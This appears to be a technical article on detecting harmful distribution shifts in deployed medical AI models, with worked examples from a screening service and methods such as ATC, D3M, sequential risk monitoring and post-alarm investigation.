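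A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before it chooses a signal. If doctors read the predicted risk as a number, calibration matters and the mean probability is reasonable to monitor. If the system only sorts scans by urgency, the ranking matters more, and the mean probability could mislead. These recommendations are tentative because Badea and colleagues planned formal tests only for the Brier score and describe the other two columns as exploratory.

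Output monitors are sometimes more sensitive than feature monitors. In a follow-up with two other networks, the researchers added a constant to all the raw outputs. The output monitor detected the shift in all four cases with a medium or large constant, and the Brier score got worse. The feature monitor missed the shift in all six cases, including the two with a small constant.

Both of the main networks fell short of the study's quality threshold, an AUROC of 0.75, scoring 0.733 and 0.714 on the new X-rays. The researchers disclose this and kept the networks anyway. The low scores don't affect the constructed shift, which follows from algebra and would work on an excellent model with the same kind of last step. The ranking of signals is less certain. In the follow-up, where both networks scored above 0.75, the mean probability was again the best predictor of Brier harm, but the feature signals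 also beat the baseline.

The image changes were also artificial, and simple changes of this kind may poorly predict how real shifts affect performance. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares several ways of simulating shifts in chest X-rays by how closely the resulting performance changes match those in real shifted data. Changing the sharpness was the best of the simple methods, but its correlation with the real performance changes was only 0.30. The correlation was 0.93 for counterfactual images, which imitate how an X-ray would look under different conditions, such as with a different scanner.

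### Reweighting the reference cases

The simplest way to estimate harm under covariate shift is to reweight the labelled reference cases the hospital already has so that they represent live ones, using weights like those in WATCH. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the weight as the ratio Q(x)/P(x), which measures how much more common a kind of input has become.

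Suppose the share of poor images in the invented screening service has risen from 10% to 50%. Each poor reference image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each good one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The 10,000 reference examinations include 500 diseased patients, 50 with poor images and 450 with good ones. The system flagged 35 of the 50 and 405 of the 450. The weighted number of correct flags is 35 × 5 + 405 × 0.556 = 400, so the estimated sensitivity is 400/500, or 0.80. The clinic can calculate this as soon as it knows the new share of poor images, whereas waiting for enough labels could take most of a year.

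The precision of the estimate is limited by the number of diseased patients with poor images in the reference data. With 50 such patients, the true overall sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.87. A manufacturer could narrow this range before release by including more such patients in the validation data.

Reweighting also assumes that the new poor images resemble the old ones, because it can't account for a kind of image that the reference data don't contain. If the old ones were slightly blurred because patients moved, and the new ones have a dark patch from a dirty lens, the sensitivity of 0.70 may no longer apply.

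A single recorded attribute rarely captures the whole shift. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called PAPE for yes-or-no predictions from tabular data, such as laboratory results. PAPE is designed for covariate shift, so label shift or concept shift could make its estimates wrong.

### Estimating performance from the model's confidence

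A model's confidence may also help estimate how often it is right. If the predicted risks are calibrated on the live data, the average risk in each group estimates the share of its patients who have the disease. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) describe how to estimate the usual performance measures this way in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*.

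In 1,000 examinations, the screening service flags 139 patients. If their average predicted risk is 0.317, about 44 of them have the disease. If the average risk among the other 861 is 0.007, the service has missed about six. The estimated sensitivity is 44/50, or 0.88.

This estimate depends heavily on very small risks. If the true average risk among the unflagged patients were 0.014 instead of 0.007, the service would have missed 12 patients, and its sensitivity would be 0.79. A calibration error of less than one percentage point would therefore hide a nine-point fall in sensitivity. In Flühmann and colleagues' experiments on chest X-rays, this method estimated overall accuracy fairly well but estimated sensitivity considerably less well. It failed completely to estimate the share of flags that were correct, probably because the models were poorly calibrated.

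Garg and colleagues introduced a method that does not take the confidence values at face value. Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, works in two steps:

1. On labelled reference cases, find the threshold t for which the share of cases with confidence above t equals the model's accuracy.
2. Estimate the live accuracy as the share of live cases with confidence above t.

If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 reference cases, the threshold t is the confidence level it exceeds on 900 of them, perhaps 0.72. If its confidence exceeds 0.72 on only 840 of 1,000 live cases, the estimated accuracy is 84%. A related method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the reference accuracy. If reference accuracy was 90% and average confidence falls from 94% to 89%, the estimate is 85%.

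Garg and colleagues tested ATC mostly on everyday photographs, but also on several WILDS datasets. On the satellite images of FMoW, its estimates were off by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.8 for average confidence alone. It did much worse when the live data contained unfamiliar varieties of a familiar class. On four such datasets, its average errors ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and the other methods they tested did worse.

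ATC works only if predictions made with a given level of confidence keep the same error rate. Garg and colleagues use a simple theoretical model to show how this condition can fail. If the clearest cases stop arriving, leaving cases that give weaker evidence about the answer, ATC overestimates accuracy.

Flühmann and colleagues extended ATC to medical measures by setting separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged patients. They trained models to detect three conditions on each of three large public collections of chest X-rays, and tested every model on all three collections. Across all the methods, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points on images from the collection a model was trained on, and by about five points on images from the other two. A five-point error would make an accuracy estimate useless to the screening service, because only 5% of its patients have the disease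 and a fall in sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.80 therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

They also simulated a shift with a known cause by adding two white bars to X-rays, mostly those that showed fluid around the lungs, so that the model learned to rely on the bars. The bars were a correct cue in 80% of the training and validation images. As they made images with misleading cues more common in the test data, real performance fell. The estimates also fell but remained too high. Monitors of this kind are likely to overestimate performance when a model has relied on a shortcut that stops working, because the model often remains confident.

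Every method gave some poor estimates when the disease became more or less common. Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% in the original data. The original forms of ATC and difference of confidences gave good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which a label shift leaves unchanged, but poor estimates of the share of flags that are correct. The versions with separate thresholds estimated the share of correct flags well, but sensitivity and specificity poorly. A hospital would need to know that it faced a label shift to tell which estimate to trust. The researchers therefore recommend combining these methods with tests that detect and identify the shift.

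### Learning to predict errors

Confidence uses only the model's own output, but a second model can learn where the first one tends to fail. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues take this approach in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. As Badea and colleagues describe it, the method has three stages:

1. Use labelled reference cases to train an error estimator, a second model that predicts how wrong the main model is on each case.
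2. Use other labelled cases to choose two cut-offs. One defines a truly large error, and the other sets the predicted error above which the monitor marks a case. The chosen pair should catch as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of wrongly marked cases under a limit.
3. Track the share of marked cases in the live data and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen, with a guarantee on false alarms that allows for repeated checks.

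The second stage makes the method more tolerant of a noisy estimator. The predicted errors can be numerically inaccurate as long as they separate bad cases from the rest often enough for the share of marked cases to be informative.

Badea and colleagues built a simplified version without the repeated checks and allowed up to 20% of the marked cases to be wrong. It detected 80% of the large errors for one network and 67% for the other. But it predicted the rise in the Brier score no better than the baseline, and they warn against judging the original method by this result. Their error estimator explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. In the follow-up with two other networks, the same procedure outperformed the baseline.

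The method assumes that marked cases are as likely to be real errors after the shift as before it. Whether this holds depends partly on the estimator's inputs. Suppose half of the screening service's images become poor, and the service therefore misses ten patients per 1,000 examinations instead of six. The four extra patients have low risk scores, as do hundreds of healthy people. An estimator that receives only the scores, as in Badea and colleagues' version, would predict small errors for all four. An estimator that also receives the image quality could learn from the reference data that low scores are less reliable on poor images. Neither estimator would help if a new camera made the model confidently wrong in a way that never occurred in the reference data.

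### Disagreement between plausible models

Different models can fit the same reference data equally well. Suppose almost every diseased patient in the reference data has both small haemorrhages and yellow deposits in the retina. One model might rely on the haemorrhages and another on the deposits, and both would be accurate. If patients with only one sign begin to arrive, the models will disagree. On a yes-or-no question, one model must be wrong, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

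Detectron, a test that Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, trains alternative models to disagree with the deployed model on live cases while still agreeing with it on the training data. When the live cases resemble the training data, the alternatives can't disagree much, so the test raises an alarm if they disagree much more than they do on ordinary reference cases. The drawback is that the hospital needs the original training data and enough computing power to train networks during monitoring.

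Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M to avoid both requirements. It has three steps:

1. Train. The manufacturer builds the prediction model with a last layer that gives a range of plausible scores for each case, not just one. The average over this range supplies the model's normal prediction.
2. Calibrate. D3M draws a group of m reference cases that the model was not trained on. It samples K alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores and calculates how often each set differs from the normal predictions. It keeps the highest disagreement rate, then repeats the procedure with many other groups to learn what is usual.
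3. Deploy. D3M calculates the same figure for m live cases and raises an alarm if it is at or above a high percentile of the usual values.

If ȳᵢ is the normal prediction for case i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction in alternative set k, the figure that D3M compares is

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ},

where 1{…} is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a group has 20 cases and three alternative sets differ from the normal predictions on one, three and two of them. Then φ is 3/20, or 15%. If 90% of reference groups have a φ below 25%, there is no alarm. If a live group reaches 35%, there is.

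The next table gives detection rates on Camelyon17, where the model is less accurate on tissue from the new hospital. The target false alarm rate was 10%, and D3M stayed below it on unshifted data.

| Method | 10 patches | 20 patches | 50 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Black-box shift detection | 16% | 38% | 87% |
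| Classifier two-sample test | 11% | 59% | 59% |

Both disagreement methods detected the new hospital with very few cases. But every live patch came from that hospital, so the table doesn't show how well they would work if only a tenth of the patches did. A false alarm rate of 10% is also high for routine use, since a weekly check would produce about five false alarms a year. D3M's results also varied widely on a small heart disease dataset. With 50 patients, it detected the shift 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs of the experiment. The classifier test detected the same shift 98% of the time.

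Nguyen and colleagues tested whether D3M ignores a harmless shift, using a model that predicts from hospital records whether patients will die within 14 days. They trained the model on admissions from before 2018 and applied it to admissions from each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms at a target rate of 5%, while the comparison methods raised more. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more and more patients of other ages to the live data. Performance dropped substantially, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best comparison method.

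The hospital results are the best evidence for D3M's central claim, because the theory behind it is weaker than it looks. If there is no concept shift, and the true relation between input and answer is among the plausible alternatives, a fall in performance implies that some alternative now disagrees more with the model. Nguyen and colleagues also try to prove the reverse, that more disagreement implies worse performance. Let κ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between P and Q (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), and let ε be the model's error rate on reference data. Their proof requires disagreement with some alternative to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). But disagreement between two fixed models is an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The condition therefore can't hold if the inputs have changed at all, or if the model makes any mistakes.

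An alarm from D3M therefore indicates that the reference data no longer determine the right predictions, but the model may still be correct. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that for very flexible models, most shifts would count as harmful under their definition.

D3M can also miss harmful shifts. Suppose the alternatives disagree with the model on up to 20% of reference images because many of those are borderline. The live data contain fewer borderline images but also a new kind that the model often gets wrong, and the alternatives disagree with the model on at most 15% of them overall. D3M raises no alarm because disagreement has fallen, even though the model performs worse. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the detection rate is no better than roughly the false alarm rate, however many live cases the hospital collects. A more accurate model reduces this risk because its plausible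 alternatives can disagree with it on fewer reference images.

The manufacturer also has to train the model with the special last layer, so a hospital can't add D3M to a finished product that returns only a score.

### Ensembles that check single cases

Disagreement can also be a warning about an individual patient. Badea and colleagues cite an ensemble of monitors that assesses a brain haemorrhage detector in real time. An ensemble runs several separately trained models on the same scan. If most of them disagree with the detector, a radiologist has reason to recheck the scan. A hospital can also track the share of scans with disagreement over time.

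Disagreement between models reveals errors only when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question on 20% of scans. They never disagree if they fail on the same scans, and they disagree on 40% of scans if their failures never overlap. The disagreement rate equals the error rate only when exactly half of each model's mistakes are shared.

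Garg and colleagues tested the simplest way to estimate accuracy from disagreement. They trained two models on the same data with different random settings and used the share of cases on which the models disagreed as the estimated error rate. On product reviews from WILDS, the estimate was off by 17.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for ATC. Models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, so an ensemble for medical use should ideally combine models with different designs and training data.

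Even the models in a varied ensemble can all make the same mistake. If a hospital switches to thicker CT slices that blur small bleeds, every model might miss a bleed and call the scan normal. Because the models agree, the wrong result would look highly reliable.

A rise in disagreement can be harmless too. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of scans with a haemorrhage and 2% of scans without one. If the share of patients with a haemorrhage rises from 10% to 20%, perhaps because the hospital has become a trauma centre, disagreement rises from 3.8% to 5.6% of scans, even though the detector is as good at finding haemorrhages as before.

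### A harmful change that leaves the inputs alone

Some harmful shifts are impossible to detect without labels because the inputs don't change. Suppose the screening service adopts a new guideline that classifies milder retinal damage as disease, and the next 1,000 patients have exactly the same mix of photographs as before.

| | Old guideline | New guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 139 | 139 |
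| Diseased patients among those flagged | 44 | 60 |
| Diseased patients missed | 6 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.60 |

This is a concept shift. Sensitivity has collapsed, but the images, internal features, risk scores, predicted errors and disagreement between models are the same in both columns. A monitor without live labels has nothing else to go on. Whatever rule it uses, the chance of an alarm depends only on the distribution of the inputs, so if Q(X) = P(X), then

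P(alarm after the concept shift) = P(alarm when nothing has changed).

A test with a 5% false alarm rate would therefore detect this change 5% of the time, however many photographs the clinic had.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, the live inputs and labelled reference data determine a model's live accuracy only if they also determine Q(Y|X), the relation between input and answer in the live data. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to determine Q(Y|X), but the two assumptions can give different results for the same data.

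Suppose the service begins to flag 178 patients per 1,000 instead of 139, and the clinic records only the flags. Under covariate shift, the disease rate is still 44/139 among flagged patients and 6/861 among the others, so the service finds about 56 diseased patients and misses about six. Under label shift, sensitivity is still 0.88 and the disease must have doubled to 10% of patients, so the service finds 88 diseased patients and misses 12.

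The clinic can't tell from the flags alone whether it is missing six patients or twelve. It might find out that a nearby diabetes centre has started sending its patients to the clinic, which would make label shift more likely. Otherwise, it needs a specialist to grade some of the new photographs.

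## Using a small number of labels to check performance

The clinic can ask a specialist to grade a random sample of new photographs without seeing the system's answers. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.80, the sample has to include about

n = [1.645 √(0.88 × 0.12) + 0.842 √(0.80 × 0.20)]² / 0.08² = 119

diseased patients. The false alarm rate is again 5% and the detection rate 80%, but 1.645 replaces the earlier 1.96 because this test looks only for a decline. Only 5% of patients have the disease, so the specialist would have to grade about 2,400 examinations to find 119 of them. At 40 patients a day, that means grading every examination for 60 working days, or about three months.

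The formula treats the original 0.88 as exact. If that figure was estimated from 500 diseased patients in the reference data, allowing for its uncertainty raises the required sample to about 166 diseased patients, or 3,300 examinations.

### Choosing which cases to label

Most of those 2,400 labels would confirm that a patient is healthy. The clinic can use fewer labels by grouping examinations by risk score and sampling some groups more heavily than others. Suppose the unflagged patients include 161 per 1,000 with fairly high scores and 700 per 1,000 with very low scores.

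| Group | Examinations per 1,000 | Diseased patients | Share labelled | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 139 | 44 | 1 in 3 | 3 |
| Not flagged, higher scores | 161 | 5 | All | 1 |
| Not flagged, lowest scores | 700 | 1 | 1 in 5 | 5 |

The middle group gets the most labels because it contains most of the missed patients. On average, the sample contains 14.7 diseased patients from the first group, 5 from the second and 0.2 from the third. Counting these patients equally would give a sensitivity of 14.7/19.9, or 0.74, which is too low. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of selection restores the original numbers, 44, 5 and 1, and gives the correct sensitivity of 44/50, or 0.88.

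If eight of the ten missed patients per 1,000 are in the middle group after the decline and two are in the lowest, this design needs about 1,500 labels instead of 2,400. But those labels have to come from about 4,300 examinations, which take 108 working days to collect instead of 60. If the clinic labelled even fewer of the lowest-scoring patients, such as 1 in 20, each diseased patient found there would count as 20, and the estimate would vary so much that the clinic would again need about 2,350 labels.

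Dolin and colleagues suggest borrowing from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the cases to label, for example those on which several models disagree. This can find weaknesses quickly, but an unbiased estimate of performance requires every case to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the clinic labelled only uncertain cases, it would never find the patients whom the system misses with high confidence.

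### Tracking the error rate as labels arrive

A clinic can update its estimate with each new label instead of waiting for a complete audit. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents the alarm rule that the clinic applied earlier to image quality and that Zhang and colleagues later extended. Here the rule tracks the risk, the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It raises an alarm if Lₜ > U₀ + ε, where Lₜ is the lower bound on the average live risk after t labels, U₀ is the upper bound on the reference risk and ε is the tolerance.

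If U₀ fails with a probability of at most δ₀ and the sequence of lower bounds with a probability of at most δ₁, then

P(an alarm is ever raised while the average risk stays within the tolerance) ≤ δ₀ + δ₁.

This holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, because the losses come from true labels. The cases must be independent, but their labels can arrive late or in batches.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the rule, with a tolerance of ten percentage points, on altered handwritten digits. Moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. Some of the other changes, which included blurring and drawing a zigzag over the image, did not trigger an alarm. In a second experiment on colour photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

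The guarantee requires many labels when errors are rare. Suppose the clinic tracks the share of diseased patients the system misses. Its reference data contain 60 misses among 500 diseased patients, so U₀ is about 0.15. If the true miss rate rises to 0.20, the clinic has to show that the rate exceeds 0.15, even with a tolerance of zero. Using a bound meant for a single check, it would succeed half the time with about 250 diseased patients, which take six months to collect. A bound that holds at every check requires more patients.

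A long period of good performance can delay the alarm. To prevent this, the clinic can use a variant from Podkopaev and Ramdas that starts a new test with every case and raises an alarm when any test does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ cases, where δ is the error rate of each test. With δ at 0.05, the guaranteed average is only 20 cases, so a clinic would need a much smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also addresses detecting a change at an unknown time, and shows that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

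### Adding labels made by another model

A second model can label every case cheaply, but its labels contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues use a few true labels to correct for them. At each step, their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, estimates the risk as

R̂ = (η/N) Σ ℓ(f(x̃ⱼ), ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − η ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)].

Here f is the deployed system and ℓ is the loss. The first sum covers N cases that have only a model-made label ỹ, and the second covers n cases that also have a true label y. The number η sets how heavily the estimate relies on the model-made labels.

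Suppose η is 1 and the screening system disagrees with the second model's labels on 8% of 3,000 new photographs. A specialist grades 200 other photographs. On these, the system disagrees with the second model 9% of the time and with the specialist 12% of the time. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by about three points, and the corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%.

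The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the model-made labels are, as long as the clinic sets η using only earlier data. Zhang and colleagues can therefore use the estimate in the same alarm rule with the same limit on false alarms. But the cases with true labels must be a random sample of the live data. If only flagged patients receive a specialist's grade, the correction will be wrong for everyone else.

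Poor model-made labels don't cause extra false alarms, but they can delay real ones. Suppose each step has one true label and 15 model-made ones, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and both kinds of label produce errors equally often. With η at 1, the estimate's variance is 73% lower than with true labels alone if the two kinds of loss have a correlation of 0.9. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance is 7% higher. The remedy is to choose

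η = Cov(true loss, model-made loss) / [(1 + n/N) Var(model-made loss)],

which Zhang and colleagues estimate from recent cases. At a correlation of 0.5, this sets η to 0.47 and lowers the variance by 23%. If the model-made labels contain no useful information, η falls to about zero and the monitor relies on true labels alone.

A second drawback is that, with η at 1, a single estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues show that model-made labels speed up detection only when they reduce variance enough to outweigh the looser bound.

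The gains in their experiments were modest. In an image task, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor without live labels never raised one. In a question-answering test on a language model, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the monitor that used only true labels raised an alarm at about step 530. With η fixed at 1, adding labels from the weakest model moved the alarm only to step 528, while adding labels from GPT-4.1, the strongest, moved it to step 461. Choosing η from recent data moved these alarms to steps 509 and 450.

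In most of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a hospital. They also tested a medical question-answering model and got similar results, but they did not test a clinical prediction system.

### Monitoring as a set of planned tests

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals choose their tests, error rates and acceptable margins in advance. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They would replace occasional manual reviews with four kinds of test.

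| Test | Claim the test tries to reject | Live labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs and patient characteristics have the same joint distribution as before | No |
| Concept shift | Inputs, characteristics and correct answers have the same joint distribution as before | Yes |
| Performance | Performance has fallen by no more than a margin τ, or still meets a fixed minimum | Yes |
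| Subgroups | Inputs, characteristics and whether the system was right have the same joint distribution as before | Yes |

In their sequence, staff test performance after a shift is detected. If performance has fallen, they look for the subgroup with the largest decline among those above a minimum size, and collect more labels there. The subgroup test can detect a decline in one group even when gains in another keep the average stable.

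Planning the tests in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result and lets an outsider repeat the analysis. Dolin and colleagues argue that the alternatives are less suitable. A system that keeps updating itself needs frequent labels and has no fixed version to audit. Bayesian methods need reliable prior probabilities, which hospitals rarely have. Methods based on martingales assume that the order of cases doesn't matter, but hospital data are often correlated over time and within sites. These correlations also undermine the proposed tests, which assume that cases within each period are independent.

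The order of the tests also matters. A hospital might save labels by testing performance only after the covariate shift test raises an alarm, but it would then miss the effect of a new diagnostic guideline that left the photographs unchanged. The concept shift test could detect such a change, but it needs labels. It also can't isolate concept shift, because it tests the joint distribution, which changes when the inputs change. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for label shift first and acknowledge that separating the two is difficult when both occur.

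A performance test with few labels usually misses a decline in performance. With 30 diseased patients, the number the clinic sees in 15 working days, an exact test at the 5% level would detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.80 only 24% of the time. The clinic therefore shouldn't report a non-significant result as evidence that the system still works. To show that, it would need to start from the assumption that performance has declined unacceptably and test whether the data rule this out.

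Checking subgroups requires more labels and produces more false alarms. For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the clinic would need to label every case for about 2.4 years to find 119 diseased patients. If it tested ten such groups every month, along with the three other tests, it would run 156 tests a year and expect about eight false alarms at the 5% level. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the proportion of alarms that are false when many tests are run, but stricter thresholds require even more labels. Searching for the worst subgroup will also turn up a poor result by chance, so the clinic should check that subgroup again on new cases.

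The proposal is most practical when limited to a few important questions. The clinic could run the covariate shift test every month, test sensitivity twice a year and choose two or three subgroups in advance.

### When the labels are misleading

All of these methods can fail if the labels are wrong or come from an unrepresentative group of patients. Late outcomes are a common reason the group is unrepresentative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die within 30 days of admission, half of them in the first ten days. After ten days, the hospital knows of 50 deaths but can't yet confirm that anyone has survived for 30 days. An audit that used only the labels available so far would contain no survivors. The hospital can avoid this by waiting until 30 days after the last patient in a batch was admitted.

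Verification bias arises when the system's result influences who receives a definitive diagnosis. Suppose specialists examine every flagged patient but only 5% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, they find 44 diseased patients who were flagged and on average 0.3 who were not, so sensitivity appears to be 99%. If true sensitivity falls to 80%, it still appears to be 99%. Counting each examined unflagged patient 20 times corrects the estimate if the clinic chose those patients at random, but not if doctors chose the ones with symptoms.

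Labels that software extracts from medical reports can also change when the reporting style or the software changes. Suppose a new report template causes the software to label 1% of healthy patients as diseased. That adds 9.5 false cases per 1,000 examinations, and the screening system flags about one of them. Its apparent sensitivity falls from 0.88 to 0.76, although its answers have not changed. Having a specialist check a random sample of the labels in each period, including negative ones, would reveal the problem.

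Sometimes a model's predictions influence the labels used to check it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. An emergency department may be more likely to readmit a patient because the model rated them as high risk.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

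Treatment can have the opposite effect. Suppose a readmission model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. The hospital gives every flagged patient an early follow-up appointment, and these appointments prevent half of the group's readmissions.

| | No follow-up | Follow-up for all flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients readmitted | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Other patients readmitted | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
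| Share of flags followed by readmission | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns, but in the second column the hospital has prevented 40 readmissions. A monitor that used the recorded outcomes would report a serious decline in performance. Retraining the model on these outcomes would then lower its risk estimates for the patients who benefit most from follow-up.

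A model can also appear to improve when it hasn't. If staff lost confidence in the model and arranged follow-up for only half of the flagged patients, chosen at random, readmissions among all flagged patients would rise to 60, and the share of flags that appeared correct would rise from 20% to 30%.

One remedy is to monitor only patients who received the usual care, since the extra treatment didn't alter their outcomes. These patients tend to have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate is not representative. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk, using a version of CUSUM. They show that this is valid under either of two conditions:

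- The choice of treatment depends only on the prediction and other recorded information that the monitor takes into account.
- Doctors also use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 0.30 might have a true risk of 0.25 because doctors treat the sicker ones. If that gap stays at five points, a rise from 0.25 to 0.35 among untreated patients still means a ten-point rise for the whole group.

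The method has little usable data if doctors treat nearly everyone with a high predicted risk. In simulations, this greatly delayed detection when the change mainly affected high-risk patients. When doctors also began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the model deteriorated, the detection rate fell by 30%.

The same team tried the method on past records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and its chart had begun to rise in May. But the hospital had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the alarm may reflect a change in treatment as well as in patients.

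Another remedy is to assign treatment at random with known probabilities. If the hospital withheld follow-up from a random 40 of the 200 flagged patients, 16 of them would be readmitted. Counting each of the 40 patients five times gives 80 readmissions among 200 patients, which is the correct rate of 40%. However, follow-up would have prevented about eight of the 16 readmissions. Randomly withholding antibiotics after a sepsis alert would be much harder to justify.

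A hospital can instead estimate how likely each patient was to receive treatment and weight the outcomes accordingly. This fails if doctors always treat some kinds of patients, which becomes more likely as the model improves and doctors follow it more closely.

In their 2023 simulations, Feng and colleagues compared six procedures that account for treatment with one that ignores it. The procedure that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect a shift that affected all patients, partly because treatment had already lowered the share of correct flags, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Randomising treatment sped up detection only in some settings.

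The most consistently sensitive of the corrected procedures checked whether predictions were too extreme in any of several patient groups. It worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised data, as long as the recorded information explained the doctors' choices. But its alarms are hard to interpret, because the cause may be a problem in one small group or a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

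## Investigating an alarm and deciding what to do

After an alarm, the staff responsible for an AI system can investigate in six steps:

1. Repeat the test on fresh data.
2. Look for a fault in the pipeline, the software that collects the inputs and passes them to the model.
3. Break the change down by site, device and patient group.
4. Decide whether it is a covariate, label or concept shift.
5. Estimate the harm.
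6. Choose a response, and check afterwards that it worked.

The early steps take little effort and rarely need labels, but staff shouldn't follow this order if patients may be in immediate danger. If half of the screening service's images suddenly became unreadable, the clinic should stop relying on the system's answers for those images before looking for the cause.

### Confirming the change

Staff need fresh data to confirm an alarm because the cases that triggered it may have been unusual by chance. Suppose a hospital runs weekly tests at the 5% level, which produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. If there is one real shift a year and the monitor always detects it, 28% of alarms are real. A second test on fresh data, with a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, would confirm an average of 0.8 real alarms and 0.13 false ones a year, so 86% of confirmed alarms would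 be real.

New live cases don't correct an unrepresentative reference sample, so staff should also draw new reference cases if they have enough.

Large shifts take little time to confirm, and small ones usually do little harm in the meantime. For example, the clinic needs eight working days to confirm a rise in poor images from 10% to 15%, and the shift would cause about 0.16 extra missed patients in that time.

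### Pipeline faults

A fault in the data pipeline can look like a change in patients. For example, some laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre. A normal result of 1 milligram per decilitre is 88.4 micromoles per litre. If a software update changed the unit and the values weren't converted before reaching the model, the model would receive impossible results for healthy patients. Staff can check the units, count the missing fields and compare the date of the change with a list of recent updates.

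*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists parts of a system other than the trained model that can change its output, including preprocessing code, data interfaces and thresholds. It recommends locking the model version for each clinical release. Staff can then run a fixed set of archived cases through the live system and compare the outputs with those recorded at release. If the outputs differ, something in the software has changed. If they match, the cause of the alarm must lie in the new data or in a part of the pipeline that the archived cases bypass.

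*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an investigation with weekly scores for images from one scanner. The scores measure how far the AI's predictions have moved from their original distribution. A software update in week 6 preceded an alarm in week 7, which led to a root cause analysis and a limited rollback in week 8. Staff paused the AI, which sorted scans by urgency, while they fixed errors in preprocessing, then retested it and put it back into use. The scores were normal again by week 10.

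A hospital can prevent some alarms by testing planned changes first. The intensive care unit in Bern where Noori and colleagues tested MedLog had moved to a new data management system in 2024. The team revised the mapping between the hospital's data and the model's inputs and evaluated the models on records from the new system. They then ran the models silently for a short period before clinicians received any alerts.

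### A new laboratory test at Clalit

Sometimes the pipeline works correctly but the measurement has changed. Noori and colleagues describe a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider. Clalit uses a model with 48 features, including diagnoses, medications and laboratory results, to predict whether patients with chronic illnesses will go into hospital within a year. A nurse follows up with patients every six months to two years, depending on their predicted risk.

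Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from 2018 and early 2019, and monitored its inputs after deployment. In mid-2023, the monitor detected a shift in one feature, the patient's last value for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Investigators traced the shift to a new LDH testing kit, which Clalit had introduced centrally in March 2023.

The distribution of LDH values continued to change for another 18 months, even though the switch happened on a single date. This is probably because the feature stores each patient's latest result, so an old value remains until that patient is tested again.

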